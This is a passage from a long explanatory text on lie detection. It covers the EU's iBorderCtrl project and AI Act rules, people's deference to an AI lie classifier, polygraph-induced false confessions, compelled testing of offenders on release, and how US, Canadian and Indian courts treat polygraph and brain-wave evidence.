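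Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, requested the project's ethical and legal assessments from the EU agency that managed its grant. The agency withheld much of the material to protect the developers' commercial interests, and he sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to reconsider releasing general discussion of the ethics and legality of such technology, but could withhold details of the system itself. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on what developers choose to publish when checking a publicly funded lie detector.

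### When an algorithm makes the accusation

The iBorderCtrl plan left the final decision to a guard, as the British trial left it to officials. An experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) suggests that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. They trained a program to spot false written statements, which it did about two times in three, more often than people did. Other volunteers then judged the statements, with money at stake.

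Without the program, volunteers rarely accused anyone of lying, although half the statements were false. Only a minority asked for its prediction when offered it, but they usually followed it, including when it classified the statement as a lie. These volunteers weren't especially suspicious to begin with, but they were more willing to accuse on the program's advice than volunteers who saw a prediction without asking.

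People's reluctance to accuse others of lying lets many liars go, but it also protects honest people, and the program weakened that reluctance. The volunteers judged strangers' written statements for small sums, so border guards or benefits officials might behave differently. They might be more careful with a real person in front of them, or they might find it easier to defend a decision that agreed with the machine.

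### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk when police or migration, asylum and border authorities use them as "polygraphs or similar tools", but it does not ban lie detectors in general. A successor to iBorderCtrl would fall into this class. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Other EU or national laws may still forbid a particular use even if the system meets these requirements. A polygraph that an examiner scores by hand contains no AI, so these rules do not apply to it.

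The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

A stricter rule has applied to employers since 2 February 2025. They may not use AI to infer the emotions of people at work from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's examples of emotions include anger, embarrassment and shame, but not lying. A voice analyser that reports an employee's embarrassment as a step in judging whether they are lying therefore looks unlawful, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a tool that reports only the probability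 of a lie.

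## How lie-detector examinations produce confessions

The voice analysers in the Oklahoma jail study did no better than chance at detecting lies, but they may have made the prisoners more honest. Far fewer drug users denied all use than in the earlier survey without a machine. A sheriff who only wanted to know how many arrested men used cocaine might therefore have found the analysers useful.

### Validity and utility

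In its 2003 report, the National Research Council distinguished a lie detector's validity, its ability to separate lies from truth, from its utility. Utility covers the other effects of an examination, mainly drawing out admissions and deterring people who expect to be tested. The council argued that any technique is likely to have this utility if people believe, rightly or wrongly, that it usually catches liars and that failing it has serious consequences.

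Confessions during polygraph examinations don't show that the charts are accurate, because suspects would also confess if the charts were meaningless and they didn't know it. A detective whose examinations often end in confessions may still sincerely conclude that the charts are accurate. The Council found many anecdotes about admissions during polygraph examinations but no direct scientific evidence on the polygraph's utility. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily when examined with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is a polygraph.

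The Council also expected evidence against a technique's validity to make the technique less useful in the long run. An agency that values the polygraph mainly for the admissions it produces therefore has an interest in the public believing that it works, whatever the research shows.

### The bogus pipeline

In 1971 the American psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the "bogus pipeline", a way of using an inert machine to measure attitudes that people are embarrassed to report. The experimenter attached electrodes to a volunteer and told him, falsely, that the machine could detect what he really felt. To convince him, the experimenter made the machine appear to read his opinions on some harmless subjects, which the researchers had secretly copied from a questionnaire he had already filled in. The experimenter then asked him to predict what the machine would show on the sensitive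 subjects. A volunteer who expected the machine to expose him had little reason to give a flattering answer.

Sigall and Richard Page used the method the same year with white American students. Those who believed the machine could read their attitudes described black Americans less favourably than those who answered in the ordinary way. Roese and Jamieson combined 31 studies in *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (1993) and found that the method reliably made people give less socially desirable answers. The effect was larger when people had to guess the machine's output. The number test that polygraph examiners give before an examination has much the same purpose as the copied questionnaire.

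Roese and Jamieson concluded that the method moves people's answers towards the truth. That is reasonable for habits and prejudices that most people would rather hide, but a volunteer who admits to a prejudice risks only embarrassment. The experiments also don't show what happens when the machine is wrong about someone who trusts it, such as a suspect who has to choose between his own memory and the machine's result.

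### After the chart

When a suspect fails a police polygraph test in the United States, the examiner usually tells him so at once and starts interrogating him in the same room. The examiner says that the charts leave no doubt and interrupts any denials. Then he offers explanations that make the crime easier to admit. He might suggest to the clerk from the earlier example that Jones underpaid him, or that the clerk meant to return the $750.

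A widely taught interrogation method is named after John Reid, who founded a polygraph school. Interrogators who use it eventually ask the suspect to choose between two versions of the crime, such as a planned theft and one committed in a moment of weakness, and either choice is an admission. They then ask for a full account, which becomes the written confession.

American law gives examiners considerable freedom at this stage. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969) the Supreme Court allowed a confession although police had falsely told the suspect that his companion had confessed. In *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982) a soldier accused of rape had asked for a polygraph test. When the examiner told him afterwards that the test showed some deceit and asked him to explain it, he said that the woman had consented to sex. The court held that the examiner didn't have to repeat the warning about his rights, because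 he had already agreed to answer questions without a lawyer. A jury may therefore hear how a suspect explained a failed test even if the judge would exclude the result.

The base rate matters for confessions too. Suppose that 30 per cent of guilty people and 2 per cent of innocent people confess when an examiner confronts them with a failed test. These invented rates favour the method. Suppose also that the test flags 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of truthful people. Police who examined 100 suspects, half of them guilty, would get 12 true confessions and probably no false ones. An employer who examined 1,000 staff, 50 of them guilty, would also get 12 true confessions, but about three false ones.

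### Reilly, Deskovic and Crowe

In September 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly came home to his house in Connecticut and found that someone had killed his mother, Barbara Gibbons. State police questioned him and gave him a polygraph test the next day. The examiner told him the machine could read his brain and that he had failed. Reilly did not remember attacking his mother, but the officers suggested he had blocked it out. He came to believe he must have done it and signed a confession, which he soon withdrew.

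A jury convicted Reilly of manslaughter in 1974. Two years later a judge granted him a new trial, but the original prosecutor died before it took place. His successor found in his files a statement from two witnesses, one of them an auxiliary state trooper, that placed Reilly miles from the house at about the time of the killing. The state dropped the case.

Jeffrey Deskovic was 16 when police in Peekskill, New York, suspected him of raping and murdering a classmate, Angela Correa, in 1989. They drove him to another town for a polygraph test. He spent hours there in a small room without a parent, a lawyer or a meal. The examiner told him that he had failed and, by Deskovic's account, that the test had already shown his guilt and he only needed to confirm it aloud. He confessed, and by the end of the interview he was under a table, crying.

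DNA tests before the trial showed that the semen on the victim's body wasn't Deskovic's. The jury convicted him anyway, after prosecutors argued that it came from an earlier, consensual partner. In 2006 a DNA database matched the semen to Steven Cunningham, who was already in prison for another murder and then confessed. Deskovic had spent about 16 years in custody.

In January 1998 someone stabbed 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe to death in her bedroom in Escondido, California. Detectives questioned her 14-year-old brother, Michael, without his parents and tested him with the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer. They told him that he had failed and falsely claimed that they had found blood in his room. They also suggested that a bad side of him had killed her without his knowing. Michael eventually said that he must have done it but couldn't remember how. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 1999,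 after a laboratory found Stephanie's blood on the clothes of Richard Tuite, a homeless man whom neighbours had seen that night. A jury convicted Tuite of manslaughter, but an appeal court overturned the verdict and a second jury acquitted him. A judge declared Michael factually innocent in 2012.

Reilly and Crowe trusted the machine enough to doubt their own memories. Deskovic later said he had known he was innocent and confessed to get out of the room. A suspect who knows the polygraph's error rate might be less likely to doubt his memory, but that knowledge would have done little for Deskovic, a frightened boy who believed he could go home if he confessed.

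### The police case and the reply

Police have good reason to value these examinations, because many crimes leave little physical evidence and a confession may be the only way to find a body or an accomplice. A suspect who passes may also escape further suspicion. The *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet*, a British government paper updated in January 2024, describes two men on release from prison who failed their tests. One failed on a question about contact with children, which he had denied. When he returned home, police were waiting and found three boys in his house. The other denied having devices that could connect to the internet. Police searched his home and found phones, a laptop and several memory sticks containing indecent images of children.

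In both cases police checked the result against evidence that didn't come from the examiner, and the men's guilt doesn't depend on whether the polygraph is accurate. The factsheet doesn't report how many similar visits found nothing, so the examples show what a test can lead to but not how often this happens.

Researchers who study false confessions accept that many confessions are true, but they object that the same tactics also work on innocent people. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel asked students to type on a computer, warned them not to touch one key, and then accused them of crashing the computer by pressing it. None of them had, but 69 per cent signed a confession, and more did so when another person falsely claimed to have seen them press the key. It is much easier to believe that you pressed a key by accident than that you committed a murder. The murder cases show that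 innocent people can also confess when the stakes are higher, but nobody knows how often they do, because investigators seldom look for another culprit once they have a confession.

The best protection against a false confession is to check whether the suspect can supply facts that the police did not already have. If he only repeats what detectives have told him, his confession adds little evidence. A complete recording makes this easier to judge. Recordings of the Reilly and Crowe interrogations later let outsiders see how the admissions came about, but nobody recorded Deskovic's interrogation.

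### Compelled tests after conviction

American probation and parole officers use the polygraph on people with sexual convictions who are living in the community. According to Prison Legal News' *Tenth Circuit Finds Compelled, Incriminating Sex Offender Polygraphs Unconstitutional*, the tests are part of their treatment, and those who don't comply often lose their release. The tests are largely meant to obtain admissions, because therapists want a full account of past behaviour and supervisors want early warning of new risks. But an admission may expose the person to a new prosecution.

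Brian Von Behren was nearing the end of a 121-month sentence for distributing child pornography. His release conditions required him to complete a treatment programme, and Colorado's rules required the programme to test his sexual history with a polygraph. The examiner would ask whether, as an adult, he had engaged in sexual activity with anyone under 15. Three other questions covered sexual contact with relatives, people he had forced or threatened, and people who were asleep or unconscious. If he answered yes to any question, the examiner would ask how many times. Von Behren could refuse to answer one of the four questions, but he had to sign a contract instructing the programme to report any sexual offence to the authorities.

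A federal trial judge allowed Von Behren's test because his answers wouldn't identify a victim, time or place. The judge also noted that the examiner had conducted about 47,000 tests since 1978 and that police had never contacted him about a result. Von Behren was in the examiner's car park when the appeal court halted the test.

In *United States of America v. Brian Von Behren* (2016), Judge Seymour wrote the court's decision in Von Behren's favour. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, so the court had to decide whether Von Behren's answers could incriminate him and whether the government was compelling him to give them.

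An answer can be incriminating even if it provides only one link in a chain of evidence. Three of the questions asked him to admit to serious crimes, and a yes could have led police to investigate him. Federal rules also let prosecutors in sexual assault and child molestation cases show a jury that the defendant has committed similar acts before. The examiner had never heard from the police, but that was not a legal guarantee.

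The government had said it would try to return him to prison if he left treatment. It argued that this was not compulsion, because it would punish him for failing to complete the programme and not for staying silent. Seymour rejected the distinction, because the man's silence was the only reason he couldn't complete the programme. In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), the Supreme Court had allowed Kansas to withdraw privileges from a prisoner who refused to disclose past offences, but the threat of imprisonment was much more severe.

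The ruling still lets officials ask such questions if they guarantee that nobody will use the answers in a prosecution. They may also ask about matters that concern only a person's supervision, such as whether he has looked at pornography. The court's reasoning did not depend on the polygraph's accuracy. According to *United States v. Richards* (2020), a case summary from Mitchell Hamline law school, the court later held that a man's objection to polygraph testing was premature because the government hadn't yet threatened to penalise him for refusing to answer.

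### Testing on licence in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Offender Management Act 2007 let ministers make polygraph tests a condition of release on licence (supervised release from prison) for adults serving at least 12 months for a sexual offence. The Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act 2021 extended this to terrorist offences. Parliament addressed self-incrimination in advance by barring prosecutors from using anything people say during a session, or their bodily reactions, as evidence against them in a criminal trial.

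This protection is narrower than American immunity, which also covers evidence found by following up a compelled answer. British probation staff may pass an admission to the police, who can investigate and bring charges based on what they find. A person can also be recalled to prison without a new trial. Under HMPPS's *Polygraph Examinations* (2026), the prison and probation service's current policy, an admission made during the session can justify recall, but a failed test alone cannot. Staff must also consider enforcement if someone refuses to cooperate or tries to sabotage the test.

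Probation officers conduct the examinations after training to American Polygraph Association standards. The first normally takes place 8 to 16 weeks after release. People who pass return after about six months, and those who fail return after about three. The examiner reveals the result in an interview after the test, and HMPPS notes that people may then disclose things that explain it. An innocent person who fails also has a motive to offer an explanation, even a trivial or invented one.

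HMPPS also requires examiners to delete the video of a session within a month of the test, once the report is complete. Each examiner keeps one recording a month for training. Someone who disputes the examiner's account at a later parole hearing may therefore have no recording to rely on.

The policy relies on the polygraph's accuracy more than the ban on automatic recall suggests, because several passes in a row can contribute to a lower risk rating and to suspending the tests. If three in ten people on licence were breaking their conditions, and the test had the 80 and 16 per cent rates used above, about one in 11 of those who passed would be breaking them. The government's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet* puts the polygraph's accuracy at 80 to 90 per cent, citing the American Polygraph Association's review. But most of the research in that review concerned a known event, whereas asking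 whether someone has broken any licence condition is closer to screening.

### Disclosures and reoffending

The evidence for British testing consists mainly of counts of disclosures. In an early trial with volunteers, probation officers reported new and relevant disclosures in 70 per cent of first tests, but for only 14 per cent of untested offenders over the previous six months. The odds of a disclosure were about 14 times higher with the test (70:30 compared with 14:86). But people who agree to a polygraph test may already be more willing to talk.

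A mandatory pilot in the Midlands followed in 2009. University of Kent researchers evaluated it in the Ministry of Justice's *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot* (2012) and found that 76.5 per cent of the tested offenders made at least one significant disclosure, about 25 percentage points more than in an untested comparison group. Probation staff also took more action to protect the public. The government introduced testing nationally in January 2014. According to the factsheet, examiners have since tested sexual offenders more than 7,000 times, with significant disclosures in two-thirds of tests.

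These are large differences, and some of the disclosures probably prevented harm. But the Kent researchers counted a disclosure as significant if it was new and changed how staff supervised, assessed or treated the person, whether or not anyone had confirmed it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the polygraph from that of the session around it, which typically takes two or three hours and includes detailed questions about the person's life. The same interview with an inert machine, or no machine, might have produced some of the extra disclosures.

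*The use and operation of counter-terrorism polygraph examinations* (Keeton, Gerasimov and Pearce, 2023) reviewed the first two years of testing people with terrorist convictions. Examiners carried out 88 examinations of 39 people. People failed 31 of the examinations and disclosed information about risk in 63, so in at least 32 they disclosed something without failing the test. Disclosures led to the recall of three people, and a fourth returned to prison partly for not complying with the testing.

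Staff told Keeton and colleagues that people became more open over time. Most of the eight tested people who answered a survey said the polygraph had not changed how honest they were. Both groups had reasons to answer as they did, and only about a fifth of those surveyed replied. There were too few cases to study the effects statistically.

Fewer studies have examined reoffending. In 2007 Robert McGrath and colleagues compared 104 men in Vermont whose sex-offender treatment included polygraph tests with 104 similar men whose treatment didn't. Over five years, the two groups did not differ significantly in new charges for sexual offences. Fewer of the tested men faced charges for non-sexual violence (2.9 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent). That is a difference of about nine men, and it was the only significant one among several the researchers looked for, so it could be due to chance.

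A randomised trial in England could provide stronger evidence. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 allowed a three-year pilot, which began in July 2021, with people on licence for domestic abuse offences. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Domestic Abuse*, the plan was to test one group after three months and then every six months, leave another group untested, and compare their compliance, recalls and reoffending. Liberty, a civil liberties group, told Parliament that the pilot was a disproportionate use of technology. Solicitors Journal's *Lie detection tests for convicted domestic abuse offenders is a costly distraction* put the expected cost at £5,000 per offender, based on £1.5 million for about 300 people.

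Random assignment to the two groups makes this design stronger than that of the earlier pilots, but it still can't separate the polygraph's effect from the interview's. The government promised to lay the evaluation before Parliament and use it to decide whether to extend testing.

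## How courts decide whether a lie-detector result is evidence

When Parliament let ministers impose polygraph tests on people on licence, it barred prosecutors from using the sessions as evidence in a criminal trial. American judges have also kept most polygraph results from juries, but they developed their rules case by case, usually when a defendant who had passed a test wanted the jury to know.

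A trial judge decides which evidence jurors may hear. Suppose the clerk accused of taking $750 passes a polygraph test and wants the examiner to testify in an American federal court. The judge decides whether the result is relevant to the case and whether the examiner's method is reliable enough to count as expert knowledge. The judge may still exclude a relevant, reliable result if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. If the judge admits the result, jurors may still disbelieve it. Excluding it is not a finding that the clerk is lying, or even that the test was wrong.

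### Frye and general acceptance

In November 1920 a gunman killed R. W. Brown, a doctor and insurance company president, in Washington. The following year police arrested James Frye for other offences, and he confessed to the murder. He later withdrew the confession, claiming he had confessed so that he and a detective could share the reward money. According to *Frye's Backstory*, his alibi failed, and his two young lawyers had little else to offer when William Marston agreed to test him for free.

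Marston measured Frye's systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat, while questioning him in jail. Associate Justice Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. The United States*, summarised the theory that telling the truth takes no effort, but a liar struggles to control the fear of detection, and the struggle raises blood pressure. Under this theory, a nervous but truthful person's pressure should start at its highest and fall as the questioning goes on, while a liar's should climb as the questions approach the crime. Marston concluded that Frye's confession was false and his denial true.

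The trial judge refused to let Marston testify or repeat the test in front of the jury. By Marston's account, the judge objected that Marston had tested Frye weeks before Frye gave evidence, so the result could not show whether Frye was truthful in court. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, which spared him a possible death sentence. Marston credited his test for the verdict because the jurors had heard the lawyers offer it, but he was not impartial about its influence.

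The appeals court upheld the exclusion in two pages. Van Orsdel wrote that it is hard to tell when a discovery stops being experimental, but that the discovery must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Marston's test did not have that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. Other courts adopted this requirement, now known as the Frye test, and some states still use it.

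The Frye test lets judges who can't assess an experiment rely on experts who can, but the judge still has to choose which field's experts count. Polygraph examiners accept the polygraph, so it would pass if only their opinion counted, but psychologists and physiologists disagree about it. The test can also exclude a new method that works, until enough scientists accept it.

### Admission by agreement

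Some states admit a polygraph result if both sides agreed to the test in advance. In 2014, *Frye's Backstory* counted 15 states that did so and 29 that always excluded polygraph results. Arizona's Supreme Court set influential conditions in *State v. Valdez* (1962). The prosecutor, the defendant and the defendant's lawyer must sign a written agreement, and the judge can still exclude the result if the examiner was unqualified or the conditions were poor. The other side can cross-examine the examiner. The judge also tells jurors that the result doesn't prove any part of the crime, and at most indicates whether the defendant was truthful during the test. California, Georgia and Ohio also admit results by agreement.

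Supporters of admitting polygraph results by agreement argue that the parties to a trial may give up many protections, and that a defendant who can plead guilty can also accept the risk of a failed test. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed such agreements until it changed its position in *State v. Dean* (1981). An agreement does not make the test more accurate or make it easier for jurors to judge what the result is worth. The supporters' argument explains why it is fair to hold the defendant to the agreement, but it is no reason for a jury to trust the result.

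New Mexico goes furthest, because its courts generally admit polygraph results without an agreement. Its rules of evidence require a recording of the examination.

Some federal judges have also moved away from a complete ban. In 1989, Julio Piccinonna, who had been convicted of lying to a grand jury, persuaded a federal appeals court to reconsider its ban. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Polygraphs*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, describes two ways the court then allowed results into evidence. Both sides could agree to the test beforehand, or one side could offer the result to support or attack a witness's testimony. In the second case, that side had to notify the other and give the other side's examiner a chance to test the witness on much the same questions.

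### Daubert and a van full of cocaine

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Trial judges now had to assess the science for themselves. They could consider whether researchers had tested the method, whether the work had been peer-reviewed and published, how often the method was wrong, whether standards governed its use, and whether scientists generally accepted it. No single factor was decisive, so judges could now admit evidence from a method that lacked general acceptance.

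Frank Cordoba's case shows how little this helped the polygraph. Police stopped him driving a van that contained 300 kilograms of cocaine, and he said he hadn't known it was there. He passed a polygraph test, but the trial judge excluded it automatically and the jury convicted him. In 1996 the federal appeals court for the western states, known as the Ninth Circuit, ruled that an automatic ban did not survive *Daubert*. It sent the case back, and Judge Gary Taylor (1998), in *United States v. Cordoba*, excluded the result again after a two-day hearing:

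| Consideration | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers had tested the polygraph in the laboratory and the field, though critics disputed their results |
| Peer review | Hundreds of published articles, many of them reviewed |
| Error rate | Unknown for real examinations |
| Standards | None that controlled how examiners worked |
| General acceptance | None for proving facts in court |

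David Raskin, the psychologist who helped develop the Utah scoring system, testified for Cordoba that a good comparison question test was wrong 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Taylor did not accept that this rate applied to real examinations, where the examiner's skill, the setting and the person's efforts to beat the test all vary. This left the error rate in real examinations unknown, though not necessarily high. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, Judge Melvin Brunetti (1999), in *United States of America v. Frank Javier Cordoba*, upheld Taylor's finding and noted that the Office of Technology Assessment had given a similar warning in 1983.

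To show general acceptance, Cordoba's lawyers offered surveys of psychophysiologists, who study how mental states affect the body. In the surveys, 62 per cent called the polygraph a useful diagnostic tool when considered with other information. Taylor pointed out that this did not mean they thought it fit for court. Another federal judge had heard of two studies in which only 36 per cent of the relevant scientists considered the comparison question test scientifically sound.

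The examiner who tested Cordoba wrote his report before the test, made no recording and worked in a place full of distractions. Two of his four questions supposedly about the crime concerned facts that nobody disputed. Raskin, the field's leading defender, acknowledged many of these irregularities but still considered the test reliable enough for the jury to hear. Taylor took Raskin's failure to find serious fault with an obviously faulty test as strong evidence that the field had no adequate standards. Raskin also disagreed with the military's rule that a person who fails one question can't pass the test.

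Brunetti also upheld Taylor's decision that the danger of unfairly influencing the jury outweighed the value of such a flawed test. Judge Alfred Goodwin agreed with the outcome but thought common sense was enough to reach it. A defendant could secretly take test after test until he passed, and bring only that result to court. If a guilty man has a one in five chance of passing each test, and the attempts are independent, he has about a two in three chance of passing at least one of five. An agreement before the test prevents this, because the defendant has only one attempt and the prosecutor can use a failure against him.

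The Ninth Circuit decided only that Taylor had acted within his discretion on the evidence before him, not that every polygraph test fails the *Daubert* standard. In a 1995 case, *United States v. Crumby*, an Arizona judge had admitted polygraph evidence under the same standard after the government called no expert and did not dispute Raskin's error rate. But defendants rarely get such evidence admitted, and in 2000 the Ninth Circuit upheld another exclusion in *United States v. Benavidez-Benavidez*, in an opinion by Judge Sidney Thomas.

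### Airman Scheffer's test

Edward Scheffer, an airman in California, worked as an informant for Air Force drug investigators. In April 1992 he gave them a urine sample. Three days later, before the laboratory reported its findings, he took a polygraph test with one of their examiners. He denied using illegal drugs since joining the Air Force, and the examiner saw no sign of deception. The laboratory then found methamphetamine in the urine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said that he had not knowingly taken drugs and asked to introduce the polygraph result.

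Military Rule of Evidence 707, which the President issued in 1991, bars polygraph results, examiners' opinions and any mention of a person taking or refusing a test, even if both sides agree to admit the result. The military judge therefore refused Scheffer's request, and the court-martial convicted him. A military appeals court ruled, by three votes to two, that a complete ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

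The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–1. In *United States v. Scheffer*, Justice Clarence Thomas (1998) wrote that governments may exclude categories of evidence unless the exclusion is arbitrary or out of proportion to its purpose. Eight justices agreed that the ban was a reasonable way to keep out unreliable evidence. Published estimates of the polygraph's accuracy ranged from about 87 per cent to little better than a coin toss, and nobody could know whether an examiner was right in a particular case. The eight also agreed that the ban did not seriously damage Scheffer's defence, because he could still testify and present facts about the alleged crime.

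Only Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices Scalia and Souter joined Thomas in two further arguments. They thought polygraph evidence could weaken the jury's role in deciding whom to believe, and Thomas quoted an older ruling that "the jury is the lie detector". They also thought disputes about examiners and their questions would distract from the defendant's guilt or innocence.

Justice Kennedy, joined by Justices O'Connor, Ginsburg and Breyer, voted to uphold the ban because experts and courts disagreed in good faith about the polygraph, but he doubted that a complete ban was wise. He also rejected the argument that polygraph evidence would diminish the jury's role, since federal rules had long allowed most expert witnesses to give an opinion on the very question a jury must decide. He thought it inconsistent for the government to use the polygraph extensively for security decisions while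 stressing its inaccuracy in court.

Scheffer's lawyer had made the same point at the hearing. The government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, replied that agencies used the polygraph as "an investigative tool", according to the Los Angeles Times (1997), and that a failed test led to more questions but did not prove a lie. That distinction is sound, since a detective can follow up a clue that is too weak to rely on as proof. But Scheffer wanted to use the result to raise a doubt, which requires less than proving guilt.

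Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought the court had undervalued that interest. He wrote that the majority's reasoning would let a court exclude alibi witnesses as long as the defendant could testify himself. Thomas answered that an alibi witness knows something about the events, while an examiner gives only an opinion on whether someone was truthful on another occasion. Stevens considered the polygraph result evidence of Scheffer's state of mind three days after the urine test, and therefore relevant to whether he had knowingly taken the drug.

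Stevens also argued that courts accept worse evidence. He described an experiment with 80 volunteers in which the polygraph examiner identified the culprit in 95 per cent of the groups where he reached a verdict, while an eyewitness did so in 64 per cent. The study was small and used a mock crime, but the comparison is a fair challenge to judges who demand a known error rate only from the polygraph. Stevens thought a passed test was more reliable than a failed one, because when the polygraph is wrong, an innocent person has usually failed. The Office of Technology Assessment's averages from real cases support this.

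The ruling allows but does not require governments to ban polygraph evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Ban on Use of Polygraph Evidence Does Not Amount to Abridgement* found that many federal circuits had no automatic ban and left the decision to trial judges.

### If the test were perfect

If a lie detector never made a mistake, no one could argue that its results were unreliable. Most disputes about examiners would also disappear, because a court would only have to confirm that the operator had used the instrument properly. Judges would have no reason to fear that jurors would give the result too much weight.

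Thomas's claim that judging credibility belongs to the jury would still stand if lie detectors were perfect. He contrasted polygraph examiners, who add another opinion about whether a witness is truthful, with fingerprint and DNA experts, who report facts that jurors can't discover for themselves. But jurors can't reliably detect lies either. In experiments where half the speakers are lying, people who watch them judge correctly only about 54 per cent of the time. A perfect lie detector would therefore give jurors information they lacked, as a DNA test does.

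A lie detector that worked perfectly would usually leave jurors something to decide. A sincere but mistaken eyewitness would still pass, and so would a defendant who truly thought he was in danger when he struck someone. The jurors would have to decide whether his fear was reasonable. In a case like Cordoba's, however, a truthful answer to "Did you know there was cocaine in the van?" would settle almost everything. Anyone who still wanted to keep that answer from the jury would have to value the jurors' judgement for some reason other than its accuracy. One could defend that view, but only by knowingly risking the conviction of an innocent driver. Five of the nine justices in *Scheffer* did not accept that view.

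The argument that real polygraph evidence would mislead jurors is strongest when it rests on the test's unreliability. Suppose a test clears 84 per cent of truthful people and 20 per cent of liars, and the other evidence has left jurors 99 per cent sure that the defendant is guilty. If the defendant passes, they should still be about 96 per cent sure, but jurors who thought the polygraph infallible would acquit. If the other evidence had left them only 90 per cent sure, a pass should reduce their confidence to about 68 per cent, and careful jurors might also acquit.

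Some evidence suggests that jurors can be careful with polygraph results. Stevens cited experiments by Cavoukian and Heslegrave (1980), in which mock jurors weighed a polygraph result alongside the other evidence. In one experiment, expert testimony about the polygraph's limits eliminated the result's effect. Mock jurors don't decide real cases, but these findings suggest that a warning could protect a jury with fewer drawbacks than a complete ban.

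### Canada's objection to oath-helping

Canada's Supreme Court has excluded polygraph evidence for reasons that do not depend on its accuracy. It first considered such evidence in the case of Romeo Phillion, who confessed to a murder, withdrew the confession, passed a polygraph test and did not testify at his trial. According to Courthouse Libraries BC's *Admissibility of polygraph test results as evidence in Canada courts*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that the result was hearsay and "self-serving, second-hand evidence". In 2009 Ontario's Court of Appeal overturned Phillion's conviction because prosecutors had not disclosed a police report supporting his alibi. His polygraph result may have been correct, but one case can't show how accurate the test is in general.

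In *R. v. Béland* (1987), two men accused of conspiring to commit a robbery offered to take polygraph tests to support their testimony. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to admit the results by five votes to two. The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Polygraph tests* summarises four rules that the evidence would have broken. A party may not call a witness merely to vouch for another witness's honesty (oath-helping). A party also may not prove that a witness has told the same story before, or use a particular past event, such as answering truthfully in a test, as evidence of good character. Finally, experts may testify only on matters beyond the ordinary understanding of a judge or jury, and the court thought credibility was not one of them.

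Justice McIntyre, who wrote the main opinion, said that his view did not rest on fear of the polygraph's inaccuracies, so the first three rules would apply even to a perfect machine. The rule about experts is harder to defend for such a machine, because it assumes that jurors don't need help judging credibility, and the experiments on detecting lies suggest that they do.

Canadian judges have sometimes admitted polygraph results outside criminal trials. In 1995 a family court in British Columbia admitted a result from a parent accused of sexually abusing his child, and weighed it with the other evidence. More recent family cases there have followed *Béland*. A polygraph test can still affect a Canadian criminal trial if it leads to a confession. In *R. v. Oickle* (2000) the Supreme Court accepted a man's confession to setting fires, which he made after police told him he had failed a test.

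### Brain tests in India and Iowa

In a concealed information test, like those Japanese police use, the examiner reports whether a suspect recognised a detail, not whether the suspect lied. The makers of brain-wave tests offered courts the same kind of evidence. Jurors can't see recognition for themselves, so this evidence avoids much of the objection that an expert is judging credibility for them, but it still has to be reliable.

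In June 2008 a judge in Pune, India, sentenced Aditi Sharma to life in prison for poisoning her former fiancé, Udit Bharati, with arsenic. Part of the evidence was a Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature test, which the Indian neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed. Technicians recorded Sharma's brain waves while she sat silently, listening to statements about the crime, some of them in the first person. The software supposedly distinguished people who remembered doing something from those who had only heard about it, and it indicated that she remembered the murder.

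The claim that a brain test can distinguish remembering a crime from having heard about it is much bigger than the claim that a P300 brain wave shows recognition. A suspect may have heard the accusations many times from the police, so the test is useless as evidence of guilt unless it can make that distinction, and independent researchers had not shown that it could. The judge had other evidence against Sharma but treated the test as confirmation of her guilt. The Bombay High Court released her on bail in 2009 while she appealed.

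In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court ruled that officials may not force anyone to undergo brain-wave tests, polygraphs or narcoanalysis, in which a doctor gives a suspect a sedative drug to make him talk. The Indian constitution protects accused people from having to testify against themselves, and the court held that these tests, unlike a fingerprint or a blood sample, extract testimony because they reveal what a person knows. It also held that forcing people to take them violates their personal liberty.

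People may still volunteer, if they have access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate. Even then the result is not admissible by itself, because the person does not consciously control the responses. But if a volunteer's test leads police to a weapon, for example, prosecutors may use that discovery. The Supreme Court applied these limits again in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), overturning a High Court order that had accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on the accused in a case about a missing wife. It added that a conviction can't be based only on a voluntary test.

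The right to refuse a lie-detector test would matter even more if the tests were perfect, because officials could then learn what anyone knew whether or not the person chose to speak. This argument gives less support to the rule excluding the results of voluntary tests, since an innocent person who wants to take a perfect test does not need protection from it.

Terry Harrington did want to be tested. An Iowa jury had convicted him in 1978, as a teenager, of murdering a security guard named John Schweer. In 2000 Lawrence Farwell, the inventor of "brain fingerprinting", showed him phrases about the crime and about the concert he gave as his alibi. Farwell reported that Harrington's brain responded to the details of the alibi but not to those of the crime. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a murderer may forget details in more than 20 years, and a man can remember a concert without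 having been there at the time of the killing.

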